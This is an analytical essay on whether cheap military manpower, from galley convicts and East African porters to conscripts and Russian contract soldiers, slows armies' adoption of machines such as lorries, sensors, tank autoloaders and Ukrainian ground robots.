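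| Belgium | down 19% | down 17% | down 40% |
| Netherlands | down 13% | down 7% | down 23% |
| Italy | down 24% | down 24% | down 50% |
| Spain | up 7% | up 3% | up 101% |

Only Spain fits the hope that money saved by having fewer soldiers would go into equipment. In the other four countries, equipment lost more funding than personnel did. Governments took some of the savings as budget cuts. According to Williams, much of the rest went to attracting and training volunteers, which cost more than planners had expected, and to redundant bases that politicians kept open. Armies also kept paying older soldiers, including 47-year-old corporals in Belgium, because strong job protection made them hard to dismiss.

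Equipment per soldier may still have risen, because troop numbers fell sharply. The Dutch armed forces' share of the country's labour force halved between 1990 and 2000, from 1.8 to 0.9 percent, a steeper fall than the 23 percent drop in equipment spending. But Germany's armed forces shrank from 2.5 to 1.0 percent in the same decade with the draft in place, so the end of the Cold War alone could have produced most of the Dutch change.

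Bove and Cavatorta tried to separate these influences statistically by controlling for income, inflation, interest rates, the size of the budget and events that affected all countries in a given year. They found that ending the draft had no statistically significant effect on how the budget was divided in 1990–2008. They estimated that equipment's share rose by 1.9 percentage points, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or somewhat negative.

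They also examined labour costs, using income per head as a stand-in for soldiers' pay. In 1990–2008, a 10 percent rise in income went with a fall of about 2.6 percentage points in personnel's share of the budget. Almost all of that share went to operations and other running costs, and hardly any to equipment. Contracts for services usually count as running costs, so armies may have been replacing soldiers with contractors more than with machines, as the Pentagon did.

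The five-year comparisons in the table show little about the long run, because most armies take more than five years to design and buy a new armoured vehicle.

### The return of conscription

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led several European governments to restore or widen military service. Ten NATO countries had compulsory service in 2026, according to Dengi.ua's *Conscription and Troop Strength*, and Sweden, Norway and Denmark conscript women as well as men. *The Soldier Shortage*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, says that all the Baltic and Nordic countries now have some form of mandatory service.

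Restoring the draft doesn't necessarily save the defence budget much money. Warner and colleagues cite a calculation for an American army that needed 100,000 more enlisted soldiers in 2006. An all-volunteer army of that size would have cost $28.1 billion a year. Drafting 127,000 people annually would have saved only $3.4 billion, because draftees leave sooner and training costs would nearly double. Jehn cites a 1988 study by government auditors, which found that a drafted force as effective as the existing volunteer one would have cost over $4 billion more a year in 2003 dollars.

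Germany has so far made soldiers more expensive. Its new military service law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires men born in 2008 or later to fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve. Service remains voluntary and pays about €2,600 a month before tax, roughly fifty times what a Greek conscript at an inland base receives. By the mid-2030s, the government wants 200,000 reservists and about 260,000 active soldiers, up from just over 180,000 active soldiers when the law passed. If too few people volunteer, parliament can vote for compulsory service. *Manpower Before Materiel* (2026), a forecast by the consultancy Shaping Tomorrow, predicts that decision in 2027. Germany is still trying to attract soldiers with pay, so its experience can't yet show what happens when soldiers become cheap.

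Latvia is a better test. It abolished conscription in 2007 and restored it with a law of April 2023. Men serve for 11 months, and the state drafts people by lot if there aren't enough volunteers. When the scheme began, draftees received €300 a month and volunteers €600. The government planned to increase the yearly intake from a few hundred to several thousand. Latvia's interest in drones grew at the same time, and in 2024 it and Britain began leading an international coalition to supply them to Ukraine. But this is weak evidence about whether Latvian commanders would rather send a robot or a conscript on a supply run.

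European countries as a group haven't clearly chosen people over machines since 2022. The European Conservative's *NATO Warns of European Recruitment Crisis Despite Record Military Spending* reports that, according to NATO, much of the growth in defence budgets has gone to equipment and technology. This category includes tanks, aircraft and air defence, so one country could have slowed its drone purchases without changing the overall pattern.

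Even a clear rise in drone purchases wouldn't refute the claim that cheap soldiers slow the adoption of drones, because the Russian threat increased demand for both. Suppose the threat alone would have led a country to double its spending on drones, but cheap conscripts made it spend a quarter less than it would have without them. Spending would still rise by 50 percent, which would hide the conscripts' effect. Comparing Latvia with Estonia might reveal it. Estonia faces a similar threat but never gave up its draft, so if newly cheap soldiers slow adoption, Latvia's drone purchases for its own army should have grown more slowly than Estonia's after 2023.

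Drones may also be one reason governments need the draft. The European Conservative cites soldiers in Ukraine who say that the mass use of uncrewed systems makes them feel more vulnerable and less willing to volunteer for combat. If young people elsewhere react the same way, armies will have to pay volunteers more or use conscription, and countries that face many drones could end up with both more conscripts and more drones of their own.

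## Older technologies: oars, porters, mine clearing, sensors and tank loaders

National totals don't show what happens in single jobs, so this section looks at five of them, covering what the labour cost, what the machine cost, which one the army chose, and what else could explain the choice. Mine clearing in Kuwait fits the claim about cheap soldiers well. Galleys and the porters of East Africa fit it partly, and the American sensor barrier in Laos and the automatic tank loader fit it badly.

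### Convicts at the oar

For thousands of years, Mediterranean navies fought mostly in galleys. Strategic Insights (2004) describes these as long, light ships with low sides, banks of oars and usually a single mast, with a sail to relieve the rowers.

Records from Spanish-ruled Naples in the sixteenth century give unusually exact figures for the cost of a rower. In 1560 a Turkish fleet sank a galley belonging to Stefano De Mari, a Genoese merchant-banker. He bought another with its crew, but by 1564 the authorities had freed 51 of its convict rowers. They did not replace the last 36 until 1569, so De Mari hired oarsmen and demanded compensation. Calabria's *The Cost of a Man's Life in Sixteenth-Century Naples* traces the calculation that the kingdom's accountants then made.

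A convict cost 16.54 ducats a year to feed and clothe. A volunteer earned two ducats a month, so he cost about 40.5 ducats a year if he worked all twelve months and received the same food and clothing. The accountants had heard that a dozen convicts died every year even on a healthy, well-run galley, and they valued the service of a man sentenced to the oar at about 50 ducats. On a galley with 85 convicts, replacing twelve a year at that price would add about 7 ducats to the annual cost of each one, but he would still cost roughly 40 percent less than a volunteer.

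Volunteers made up about a quarter of the rowers in the Naples fleet because the courts and slave markets could not supply enough men. When De Mari lost his convicts, he had to pay full price for their replacements. An additional convict was therefore worth a volunteer's wages to him, even if the convict cost little to feed.

Cheap rowers didn't stop navies from moving to sail. The historian John Guilmartin argued in *Gunpowder and Galleys* that galleys became more expensive to run in the sixteenth century, as food prices rose and each ship carried more men. Pay contributed little to the increase. Neapolitan volunteers still earned two ducats a month at the end of the century, despite rapid inflation. Meanwhile, cast-iron cannon became much cheaper than the old bronze ones. Sailing ships could carry rows of these cheaper guns, but galleys could make little use of them, because oars filled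 their sides and heavy guns had to go in the bow.

The low cost of forced labour may have slowed the change from oars to sails. Courts in Naples were still sentencing men to the galleys in the late 1660s. France kept a galley fleet until 1748, and Bamford (1959), in *The Procurement of Oarsmen for French Galleys, 1660-1748*, found that about a third of its oarsmen were slaves and the rest prisoners. But galleys also had military uses that sailing ships lacked, since they could move in a calm and work close to the shore. Governments also valued the galleys as a punishment, and a state that gave them up would have needed somewhere else to put its convicts. In the 1540s the Venetian captain Cristoforo da Canal recommended convict rowers partly because they would rid the cities of thieves.

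### Porters and lorries in East Africa

In 1916, Britain invaded German East Africa, most of which is now Tanzania. It could move supplies with porters, who were some of the world's cheapest labour, or with motor lorries, which were still fairly new. The task was the same as supplying a forward platoon, but over much greater distances.

State policy made porters' labour cheap. In March 1915 the army offered experienced porters from the coast 15 rupees a month, or about £1, plus food. Other employers complained that this was far more than they paid. Hodges (1978), in *African Manpower Statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-1918*, reports that the government introduced conscription that August and that pressure from white settlers then reduced ordinary porters' pay to 5 rupees.

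*World War I in East Africa* (Anderson, 2001) cites an estimate that one lorry did the work of about 30 porters. At 5 rupees a month each, 30 porters earned a total of £120 a year. If a lorry cost £720 a year to own, drive and repair, the porters' pay would be one-sixth of that, or half at the coast porters' rate.

Porters had to be fed as well as paid, so their wages understated what they cost. Staff plans allowed about two pounds of food per person per day. Suppose a porter carries 50 pounds, walks 10 miles a day and eats only from his load on the way out and back. On a route of d miles he is away for d/5 days and eats 0.4d pounds, so he delivers 50 − 0.4d pounds. The table shows how many porters would have to be on the road at any time to deliver 1,000 pounds of food a day to a force of 500 men.

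| Length of route | Food each porter delivers | Porters needed | Monthly pay at 5 rupees each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 40 lb | 125 | 625 rupees |
| 50 miles | 30 lb | 333 | 1,667 rupees |
| 100 miles | 10 lb | 2,000 | 10,000 rupees |
| 125 miles | nothing | no number is enough | – |

Lengthening the route from 25 to 100 miles multiplies the wage bill by 16, whereas tripling the pay only triples it. Relays of porters don't help, because the men in each relay also have to eat. Only food grown along the way helps. The general commanding the campaign wrote in a despatch in The Gazette that some lines needed as much as 130 miles of porter transport. In late 1916 one British division of about 5,000 fighting troops had more than 13,600 carriers and still couldn't give its soldiers full rations.

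The army eventually ran out of men to recruit as porters. Hansard (1919) records Winston Churchill, the war secretary, telling Parliament that the number of carriers peaked at about 137,000. In 1917 the general staff asked for 160,000 more. The authorities raised just under 120,000 before stopping that August, because they feared uprisings and there were no more fit men in Uganda or what is now Kenya. In one Ugandan province, doctors rejected about 34,500 of 42,000 recruits. Porters still earned 5 rupees a month, but the army couldn't recruit any more at that wage.

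The British bought lorries and light cars as fast as they could. By May 1917 they had more than 900 vehicles in East Africa and another 555 on order. Anderson thinks motor vehicles helped significantly to keep the advance going, particularly when the supply of porters shrank late that year. So an army with some of the world's cheapest labour mechanised quickly once that labour became scarce.

It might have done so sooner if the lorries had been able to get through. In a letter printed in Commercial Motor's *Our Despatches from the Front (Non 155)* (1917), a driver described days when a convoy covered five miles because the men had to dig the vehicles out of soft sand every hundred yards. In the rainy season the roads flooded. The general's despatch describes routes in two river valleys where lorries ran continuously in January and where, a month later, porters waded for miles in water above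 their waists.

On the 134 miles between the railway at Dodoma and the forward base at Iringa, the British switched between lorries, light cars and porters depending on the ground. Porters covered the stretches that vehicles couldn't cross, so adding vehicles didn't always reduce the need for porters. Rails increased hauling capacity much more than the engine alone did. According to Commercial Motor's *Our Despatches from the Front (No. 154)* (1917), a lorry built to carry about 3,400 pounds could pull 35,000 pounds after mechanics fitted it with railway wheels.

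The lorries were also badly suited to the country. A transport officer complained in Commercial Motor's *The East African Campaign* (1918) that his unit had 25 types of vehicle, most of them converted private cars, and that none had been made for the job. The army didn't always use them sensibly either. Of its six motor companies in early 1916, four served the artillery and one a balloon section, which left the director of transport with only one.

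Disease ruled out pack animals, the other obvious substitute. The tsetse fly carries a parasite that kills horses, mules and cattle. Two British divisions received 9,501 horses and mules between August and October 1916, and all of them were dead by the end of the year. The Germans had run into the same problem in peacetime. Greiner describes how colonial officials experimented with pack and draught animals but still depended on porters. During the war the Germans had no lorries either, because the British blockade cut them off from home, so they had to use porters whatever they cost.

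Disease also killed the porters. Hay and Burke (2025), in *African manpower statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-18*, estimate that 88,285 East Africans died in British service, about 83,000 of them porters and other labourers. Hodges had put the total above 100,000, but Hay and Burke found that he had presumed dead 42,476 men whom the records described as dead, deserted or missing. They estimate that 17 percent of porters from Kenya died. Hay and Burke (2026), in *Deaths and Statistics*, recovered the names of 3,422 members of the main labour corps who died. Disease, mostly dysentery, diarrhoea, pneumonia and malaria, killed 3,066 of them, and 56 died in action or of wounds.

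At that rate, five of every 30 Kenyan porters died. If the 30 served for a year, the lorry that could have replaced them would have cost £600 more than their pay, or £120 for each death avoided, which was 30 years' pay for a porter. The treasury had little financial reason to pay the difference. Hodges reports that Kenyan communities received some compensation for the missing men only after years of bitter argument. The high death rate did give the army a practical reason to want lorries, because every dead or sick porter needed a replacement and by 1917 replacements were hard to find.

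### Mine clearing in Kuwait

After the Gulf War of 1991, rich and poor countries cleared mines in the same desert at the same time, so their methods are easier to compare than those in the cases of galleys and lorries, where much else changed over time. Iraqi troops had laid huge numbers of mines in Kuwait. The Kuwaiti government divided the country into sectors and assigned them to teams from different countries, most of which had belonged to the coalition that expelled Iraq. Gartzke describes how Western firms used detection equipment while Bangladeshi soldiers searched the ground with wooden probes.

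Labour was much cheaper in Bangladesh, where average income in 1991 was about $300 a year, than in the United States, where it was about $24,000. Suppose a detector costs $3,000 a year, including repairs and batteries, and lets one person clear as much ground as two people with probes. A Western firm that pays each worker $50,000 a year would save $47,000 a year by buying it. An army that pays each soldier $1,000 would lose $2,000, so it would spend less by using probes.

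Bangladesh has no draft, so its soldiers were cheap volunteers. That makes the case useful for separating low pay from compulsion.

The price of labour still isn't the only explanation. A poor country might lack the cash to buy detectors or the technicians to maintain them, even if detectors would save money. The Western teams came from firms that specialised in clearing explosives, while the Bangladeshis were soldiers using the methods their army had taught them. There were also technical reasons to probe by hand. Many of the mines in Kuwait had plastic cases and very little metal, which made them hard to detect, and even a deminer with a good detector has to probe the ground by hand once it gives a signal.

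More than 80 people died clearing explosives in Kuwait. Judging whether probes, the cheaper method, were deadlier than detectors would require knowing how many mines each team removed as well as how many people it lost. A team with probes in a lightly mined sector could easily have had fewer deaths than a team with detectors in a densely mined one.

### Sensors over the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The United States still had a draft when it built one of the first large automated surveillance systems. From late 1967, its aircraft dropped thousands of small sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of tracks through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. Some sensors picked up sound and others vibrations in the ground. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a computer centre in Thailand, whose analysts worked out where a convoy was heading and sent bombers to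 meet it.

General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam and was now the Army's chief of staff, saw this as the future of war. In an October 1969 speech, he predicted an automated battlefield within ten years. He was confident that Americans would welcome technology that could "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

Soldiers' pay was too low to give the United States much reason to build the system. The scientists who proposed the barrier in 1966 expected it to cost about $800 million a year, and later estimates were closer to $1 billion. At the $301 a month that a recruit cost under the draft, $800 million would have paid for about 220,000 more recruits for a year, though the government would also have had to train, equip and transport them. At the $437 a month that the Gates Commission proposed for a volunteer force, it would have paid for more than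 150,000.

American deaths, however, did the government serious political harm. Almost 17,000 Americans died in Vietnam in 1968 alone, and opposition to the war was growing. The sensor barrier fits Vasquez's argument that a draft makes leaders more afraid of casualties much better than it fits the view that states waste the lives of conscripts.

But infantry weren't really available for the job. Laos was officially neutral under an agreement the United States had signed in 1962, and Washington didn't want to send an army there openly. Its main alternative was bombing without sensors. The system also shifted people into other jobs more than it reduced the number needed, since it required analysts, technicians, bomber crews and relay crews. The Air Force bought a small relay aircraft that could fly without a pilot, but usually put a pilot in it anyway.

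The results were disappointing. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71, more than American diplomats believed North Vietnam had. Drivers used decoys and alternative routes, and at night crews often couldn't tell a destroyed truck from a near miss. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the south with tanks and heavy artillery, and much of their fuel and ammunition had come down the trail.

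North Vietnam had far cheaper labour and at first relied on it to move supplies along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Porters carried the first loads in 1959, and men also pushed bicycles that could hold perhaps 200 kilograms. But the trail was hundreds of miles long, so porters had the same problem as in East Africa, and North Vietnam increasingly switched to trucks in the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union and China supplied most of them as aid. An army with cheap soldiers will readily adopt a machine if someone else pays for it and the army can find the drivers and mechanics.

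### Why the conscript army automated the tank loader

Cheap soldiers did not discourage automation in every job. The Soviet Union had cheaper soldiers than the United States, yet its T-64 tank, which entered service in the 1960s, had an automatic loader and a crew of three conscripts or career soldiers. The American M1 Abrams, which entered service in 1980, seven years after the US draft ended, had a crew of four, including a soldier who loaded the gun by hand.

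The Soviet designers wanted a small tank. A human loader needs room to stand and swing a heavy shell, and armour has to surround that space. Without him, the designers could make the turret smaller and lower, which saved weight and made the tank harder to hit. The T-72, a cheaper successor to the T-64, weighed about 41 tonnes, compared with about 54 for the first M1. Much of the gap came from other design choices, but the smaller crew compartment helped. A lighter tank could also cross more bridges and use a smaller engine.

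The autoloader made a big gun practical in the tank's small turret. Soviet engineers split the ammunition for their 125-millimetre gun into a shell and a separate propellant charge, and the autoloader rammed them in one after the other. It could keep up a steady pace while the tank crossed rough ground, which is hard for a person.

An army with cheap soldiers can still benefit from smaller tank crews if it has many tanks. With 12,000 trained crewmen, it can man 4,000 tanks with crews of three, but only 3,000 with crews of four. Soviet planners expected to fight with tens of thousands of tanks, so they may have been short of trained crews even though conscripts' pay was low. Cheap manpower may also have made small tanks more practical, because the army had so many conscripts that it could pick short men for the cramped turrets.

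In the 1960s, while the United States still had a draft, it and West Germany designed the MBT-70, a tank with an automatic loader and a crew of three. The tank became complicated and expensive, West Germany pulled out, and Congress cancelled the American version in 1971. The US Army returned to a human loader for its next tank just as soldiers were becoming more expensive.

Besides loading the gun, a human loader helped to repair tracks, refuel, carry ammunition and stand guard. If one crew member has to stay awake for eight hours at night, each person loses two hours of sleep in a crew of four, and two hours and forty minutes in a crew of three. The US Navy learned how much such work could matter after it cut its crews, and it sent some of its sailors back to sea. A good loader was also about as fast as the Soviet autoloader, at least for the first few shots, and the autoloader could jam.

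Safety was also a factor. The M1 keeps most of its ammunition behind armoured doors at the back of the turret, with panels that direct an explosion outwards. The Soviet automatic loader kept its ammunition in a ring beneath the crew, where a hit could detonate it and blow the turret off. Engineers can put an automatic loader behind a protective wall, as the French later did, so the danger came from the Soviet design rather than from automation itself.

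At today's prices, pay alone would give the United States a strong reason to automate tank loading. A specialist or corporal costs about $106,000 a year, including current health care, or $3.2 million over 30 years. An automatic loader that cost less than that over its life would save money, provided nobody had to take over the soldier's other work. After more than half a century of relying on expensive volunteers, the US Army plans to use an automatic loader in the next version of its tank, the M1E3, largely because it wants a lighter vehicle.

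Other countries' tanks don't follow the price rule either. The table sorts nine well-known tanks by how the army recruited when it introduced them.

| Recruitment | Automatic loader | Human loader |
|---|---|---|
| With a draft | Soviet T-64, Swedish Strv 103, French Leclerc, South Korean K2 | German Leopard 2, Israeli Merkava |
| Volunteers only | Japanese Type 90 | American M1, British Challenger 2 |

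Four of the six armies with a draft chose an automatic loader, compared with one of the three volunteer armies. Nine tanks are too few to show that a draft encourages automation, and the armies copied ideas from one another. However, the table does not support the idea that cheap soldiers prevented automation.

### How much five cases can prove

The tank loader disproves the rule that an army with cheaper soldiers always automates later, but one case can't disprove the weaker claim that cheap soldiers make automation less likely. Testing that claim would require knowing how many armies with cheap soldiers turned down machines that armies with expensive soldiers bought, in jobs where both had a real choice.

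Counting the cases that fit the claim is a weak test of it. If the price of soldiers had no effect and each of the five cases had an even chance of fitting, at least three would still fit half the time. The cases also aren't a random sample. Historians write about galleys and the Ho Chi Minh Trail because something memorable happened there, while few people study an army that considered a machine, found its soldiers cheaper and kept using them. The claim predicts such decisions, so relying on famous cases may understate the effect of cheap soldiers.

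The cases are better evidence about how the price of soldiers can matter or fail to matter. De Mari's accounts and the East African levy show that a forced labourer can be cheap to keep but expensive to replace. In Kuwait the wage gap was large enough that it could plausibly have determined the method by itself, although no document shows the Bangladeshi army comparing the price of a detector with a soldier's pay. The American sensor barrier depended far more on the political damage from deaths and the ban on ground troops in Laos than on draftees' pay.

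Most of these machines also needed people to operate them. A lorry needs a driver, a detector needs someone to carry it, and the sensors in Laos needed a room full of analysts. Only the automatic tank loader does its whole task by itself once a soldier has pressed a button. It is the closest of these machines to the autonomous systems that armies are buying now, but armies chose it mainly to save space and weight.

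## Ukraine and Russia since 2022

The Ukrainian and Russian armies both grew out of the Soviet army, fight over the same ground, and use aerial drones to hunt each other's supply parties. But they get their soldiers in different ways. Ukraine relies heavily on a draft and can't find enough people. Russia mobilised about 300,000 reservists in the autumn of 2022, and has since filled its front-line units mainly by paying men large bonuses to sign contracts. A Russian recruit therefore costs the state much more than a Ukrainian draftee before he reaches the front. Yet Ukraine seems to use ground robots much more than Russia.

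### A thousand missions a day

Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 2,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to Jorge Rivero, a former bomb disposal technician who writes for West Point's Modern War Institute. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, by the political scientist Lesia Bidochko (2026), reports that the government did not pay for any robots until November 2024.

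Use of ground robots has grown quickly since then. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) reports 31,398 in October, or about a thousand a day. That brought the ten-month total to about 171,000.

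Between January and May, the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230. The average unit ran about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, so total missions grew because more units took up robots.

Units differ widely from the average. Bidochko reports that robots delivered 300 tons of supplies for the 3rd Assault Brigade in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. Some robots carry 200 to 300 kilograms, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). With loads of that size, the brigade would have run 1,000 to 1,500 missions, or 13 to 20 percent of the national total for the month.

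Better record-keeping may explain some of the growth. Units log their missions in Delta, the army's battlefield management system, and earn points for missions officials verify. They can exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to log trips they might once have left out. But this is unlikely to account for a fourfold rise, especially since the government also set a target for more robots at the start of 2026 and gave manufacturers new contracts.

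### What the robots save

Trucks can take supplies only as far as distribution points behind the front. From there, soldiers move them by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on their backs. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Ground robots take over the last part of this route and carry wounded soldiers back along it. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat.

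Robot attacks get more attention but are harder to carry out. In November 2026, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* described an attack by 28 robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons. According to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026), no soldiers went with the robots, and Russian drones defeated the attack.

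Supply robots also don't last long. Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the robot manufacturer Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. At that rate, the brigade would lose 730 to 1,825 robots a year, or 5 to 12 percent of all the robots Ukrainian industry delivered in 2025. Mines, drones, small-arms fire and broken radio links stop them. Ukraine has mostly accepted these losses because armour would make the robots heavier, hotter and more expensive.

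One rescue suggests how many robots Ukraine will risk losing to save a soldier. In autumn 2025, a badly wounded man was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. If his commander thought each robot had about a one-in-seven chance of succeeding, further attempts made sense only if saving him was worth at least seven robots.

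In 2024 the Ukrainian General Staff modelled the effect of ground robots on losses. According to Bidochko, the result was that systematic use could reduce personnel losses by up to 30 percent in the units the robots support. Rivero gives the same percentage as a reduction that has already happened, which could lead readers to mistake the model's upper limit for a measurement. Losses could in principle fall by 30 percent if, for example, 40 percent of a unit's losses happened on its supply and evacuation routes and robots took over three-quarters of those trips without exposing anyone else. The reduction would be smaller in a unit that lost most of its people in their trenches.

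The robots reduce danger to soldiers far more than they reduce the need for labour. People steer nearly all of them, and each additional machine usually needs another operator. The head of Ark Robotics, a robot manufacturer, estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. In March 2026, a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch one casualty from 12 kilometres away. Ukrainian brigades also keep workshops of ten to twelve people in their drone battalions to repair and modify the machines.

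Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants robots to replace about a third of its front-line personnel by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Meanwhile in Ukraine. The corps would still need some of those people as operators and mechanics, and the rest of the army hasn't adopted the target.

Soldiers' pay probably has little to do with these decisions. A Ukrainian brigade commander who loses a driver may wait a long time for another, however much the army offers to pay. A Ukrainian soldier's shadow price is therefore probably far above his pay.

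### Counting Russian recruits through the budget

Russian officials announce recruitment totals that outsiders can't check directly. In 2024 journalists at iStories, an independent Russian outlet, found a way to estimate recruitment from public accounts. The federal government pays a fixed bonus to people who sign a military contract, and its quarterly budget reports show its spending on these bonuses. Dividing that spending by the bonus gives the number of contracts.

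The Russian army's sign-on bonus was 195,000 rubles until August 2024 and 400,000 after that, according to Meduza's *Even after doubling its sign-on bonus payment, the Russian army’s recruitment rate* (2024). At the higher rate, 40 billion rubles of government spending on bonuses in a quarter would mean that about 100,000 people signed up. iStories estimated that the army recruited about a third fewer people in the first quarter of 2024 than the Defence Ministry claimed.

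Delays between the signature, the payment and the budget report can make this method inaccurate. If a quarter of the people who shared those 40 billion rubles had signed before August and received the old bonus, the true number would be about 115,000, not 100,000.

Janis Kluge, an economist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, applies the same idea to regional budgets. Russia's regions pay their own signing bonuses, which are now much larger than the federal one. If a region offers 2 million rubles and has spent 10 billion, it has signed up about 5,000 people. Kluge's article *Millions for a Signature* used data from 37 regions, and the dataset now covers more than 40. The national estimate has to allow for the missing regions, which Kluge thinks account for about half of all regional spending.

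The methods can give very different figures over short periods. For the first half of 2026, former president Dmitry Medvedev claimed about 200,000 contracts, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian regions raise military recruitment bonuses as enlistment falls* (2026). The federal budget implied only 131,300. The regional budgets implied roughly 170,000, if one subtracts about 1,000 a day for July and August from Kluge's January-to-August total.

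Most of the gap between the two budget methods is probably due to timing, as Kluge (2026) explains in *Russian recruitment roundup, September 2026*. The federal accounts showed 127,500 contracts in the first half of 2025 and 236,400 in the second. The total of 363,900 was close to the regional estimate, which had reached 371,000 by the end of November.

### Higher bonuses, fewer recruits

Russia signed about 327,000 contract soldiers between January and November 2026, 12 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (Kluge, 2026). Recruitment spending in the regions Kluge tracks still rose 28 percent, from 220.8 billion to 283 billion rubles. The average regional bonus was 1.68 million rubles on 1 December, up from 1.28 million a year earlier.

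That 31 percent rise is partly a recovery from a dip. The average was already 1.4 million rubles at the beginning of 2025, well above a year's average salary in most regions, according to *More War, Less Money*. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation. Even so, recruits seem to have become scarcer in 2026. If as many men had been willing to sign at each level of pay as in 2025, higher bonuses should have brought in more recruits. In Bashkortostan, the regional finance ministry proposed cutting its recruitment budget in November because fewer people were signing.

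Kluge expects Russia's recruitment costs for 2026 to exceed 1 trillion rubles, including federal, municipal and company bonuses and payments to recruiters. With about 357,000 recruits for the year, that would be at least 2.8 million rubles each, or about $31,500 at the exchange rate Kluge used in October. This would be more than the price of a Zmiy, a Ukrainian mine-clearing robot, which Rivero puts at about $20,000.

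The Russian treasury pays more when a soldier dies than when it recruits him. Federal payments to the family exceed 10 million rubles, or about $112,000. If more than about 28 percent of recruits died and their families received the money, Russia would spend more on death payments than on recruitment.

Regions used to add their own death payments, but several have cut them. Bashkortostan reduced its payment in stages from 2 million rubles to 100,000, Ulyanovsk cut its own from 1 million to 50,000, and Orenburg stopped paying in July 2026. Kluge attributes the cuts to governors' need to deliver recruits, since a man deciding whether to sign doesn't want to think about his death. Moscow still has a reason to pay, because the money pacifies bereaved families and makes their neighbours envious, so people are less likely to unite against the war.

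### Recruiters, gangs and prisoners

Some people who sign contracts are not volunteers. Regions and cities have to meet recruitment quotas, and many now pay private agents for each recruit. In September 2026 the Irkutsk region offered agents a record $18,000 for enlisting a foreigner (The Moscow Times, *Siberia’s Irkutsk Region Offers Military Recruiters Record $18K Commission for Enlisting Foreigners*, 2026). That is almost as much as the average regional bonus for a recruit.

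Kluge reports in *The perils of privatized coercion* (2026) that agents in Nizhny Tagil, a city in the Urals, receive 400,000 rubles per recruit and delivered 580 men in 2025. A local prosecutor asked the city to stop paying because criminal gangs had got involved, with help from corrupt police and recruitment officers. The deputy mayor refused, saying the payments helped the city meet its targets. Elsewhere in the same region, two criminals used violence to make men sign and then took their bonuses. In *Vertragssoldaten in Russland* (2026), Petrosyan also describes recruiters abducting men and forcing them to enlist.

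The state still pays the bonus for coerced recruits, and often a commission, so they are not cheap for the budget. But the bonus understates their true cost, since a man who signs after a beating had presumably turned down the official offer.

Prisoners were cheaper because a large part of their payment was a pardon, which cost the treasury almost nothing. In 2022 and 2023 the mercenary company Wagner recruited tens of thousands of them by promising a pardon to those who survived six months at the front, and the Defence Ministry continued the practice. Russia may now rely less on prisoners. The European Union Agency for Asylum's *4.3. Contractual military service* cites a human rights lawyer who said the ministry was increasingly refusing to send people with criminal records to Ukraine. If prisoners receive smaller bonuses than other recruits or none, the budget method undercounts them.

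### In what sense Russian infantry is cheap

Infantry isn't cheap for the Russian budget. When a soldier dies, compensating his family and recruiting a replacement together cost at least $144,000. That is above the $95,000 break-even value in the hypothetical supply run, so on financial grounds alone Russia would buy the robot.

Russian soldiers are cheap partly in the sense that the army can replace them. It signs about 1,000 new ones a day, which lets it continue attacks in which many die. But this supply has limits. In a 2026 Meduza interview, *Russia’s military recruitment numbers remain steady*, Kluge called recruitment the "Achilles' heel" of Russia's war. If recruiting agents are taking whomever they can find, a growing share of recruits may also be sick, addicted or unwilling.

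Losing these soldiers also does the Kremlin little political damage. Most of the dead had signed a contract, at least formally, and their families receive more money than many Russians earn in a decade. Their deaths are less likely to turn a town against the war than the deaths of draftees. Kluge doesn't think recruitment costs alone are high enough to push the Kremlin into another mobilisation. The Kremlin appears willing to spend a trillion rubles a year to avoid one.

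This choice supports Vasquez's view of how leaders behave under a draft. But paying soldiers well hasn't ended the carelessness that Horowitz, Simpson and Stam associate with conscription. Russia pays its contract soldiers more than most of them could earn elsewhere and still sends them on very dangerous attacks, though the Kremlin might be somewhat more careless if it paid them less.

An officer at the front bears almost none of these costs. Regional governments pay much of the signing bonus, the federal government pays the bereaved family, and the battalion isn't charged for replacements. Robots may be harder for the officer to get, even if they would save the state money. The cost of a Russian soldier could therefore double without changing how supply runs are carried out, unless someone higher in the chain of command responds by sending more robots or fewer men.

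### Equipment as capital, people as renewable

Military accounting may give officers another reason to use up people before machines. In *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, Bidochko (2026) argues that most armies of the former Soviet Union inherited the same accounting system, which treats equipment as capital and people as "the renewable input". Officers have to register equipment, sign for it and face an investigation when they lose it.

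An officer in such an army might prefer to send soldiers even when a robot would be cheaper for the state. If losing a robot meant a week of paperwork and perhaps a reprimand, while losing a soldier meant a short report and a replacement the following month, the officer would keep the robot in the storeroom. Cutting the robot's price from $15,000 to $5,000 wouldn't help much if losing it still led to the same paperwork and possible reprimand.

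Bidochko argues that Ukraine now treats robots, rather than soldiers, as expendable because it can buy more robots but not more drivers, medics or infantrymen. The points system also encourages this, since a unit can earn new equipment by sending its robots out but not by keeping them in storage.

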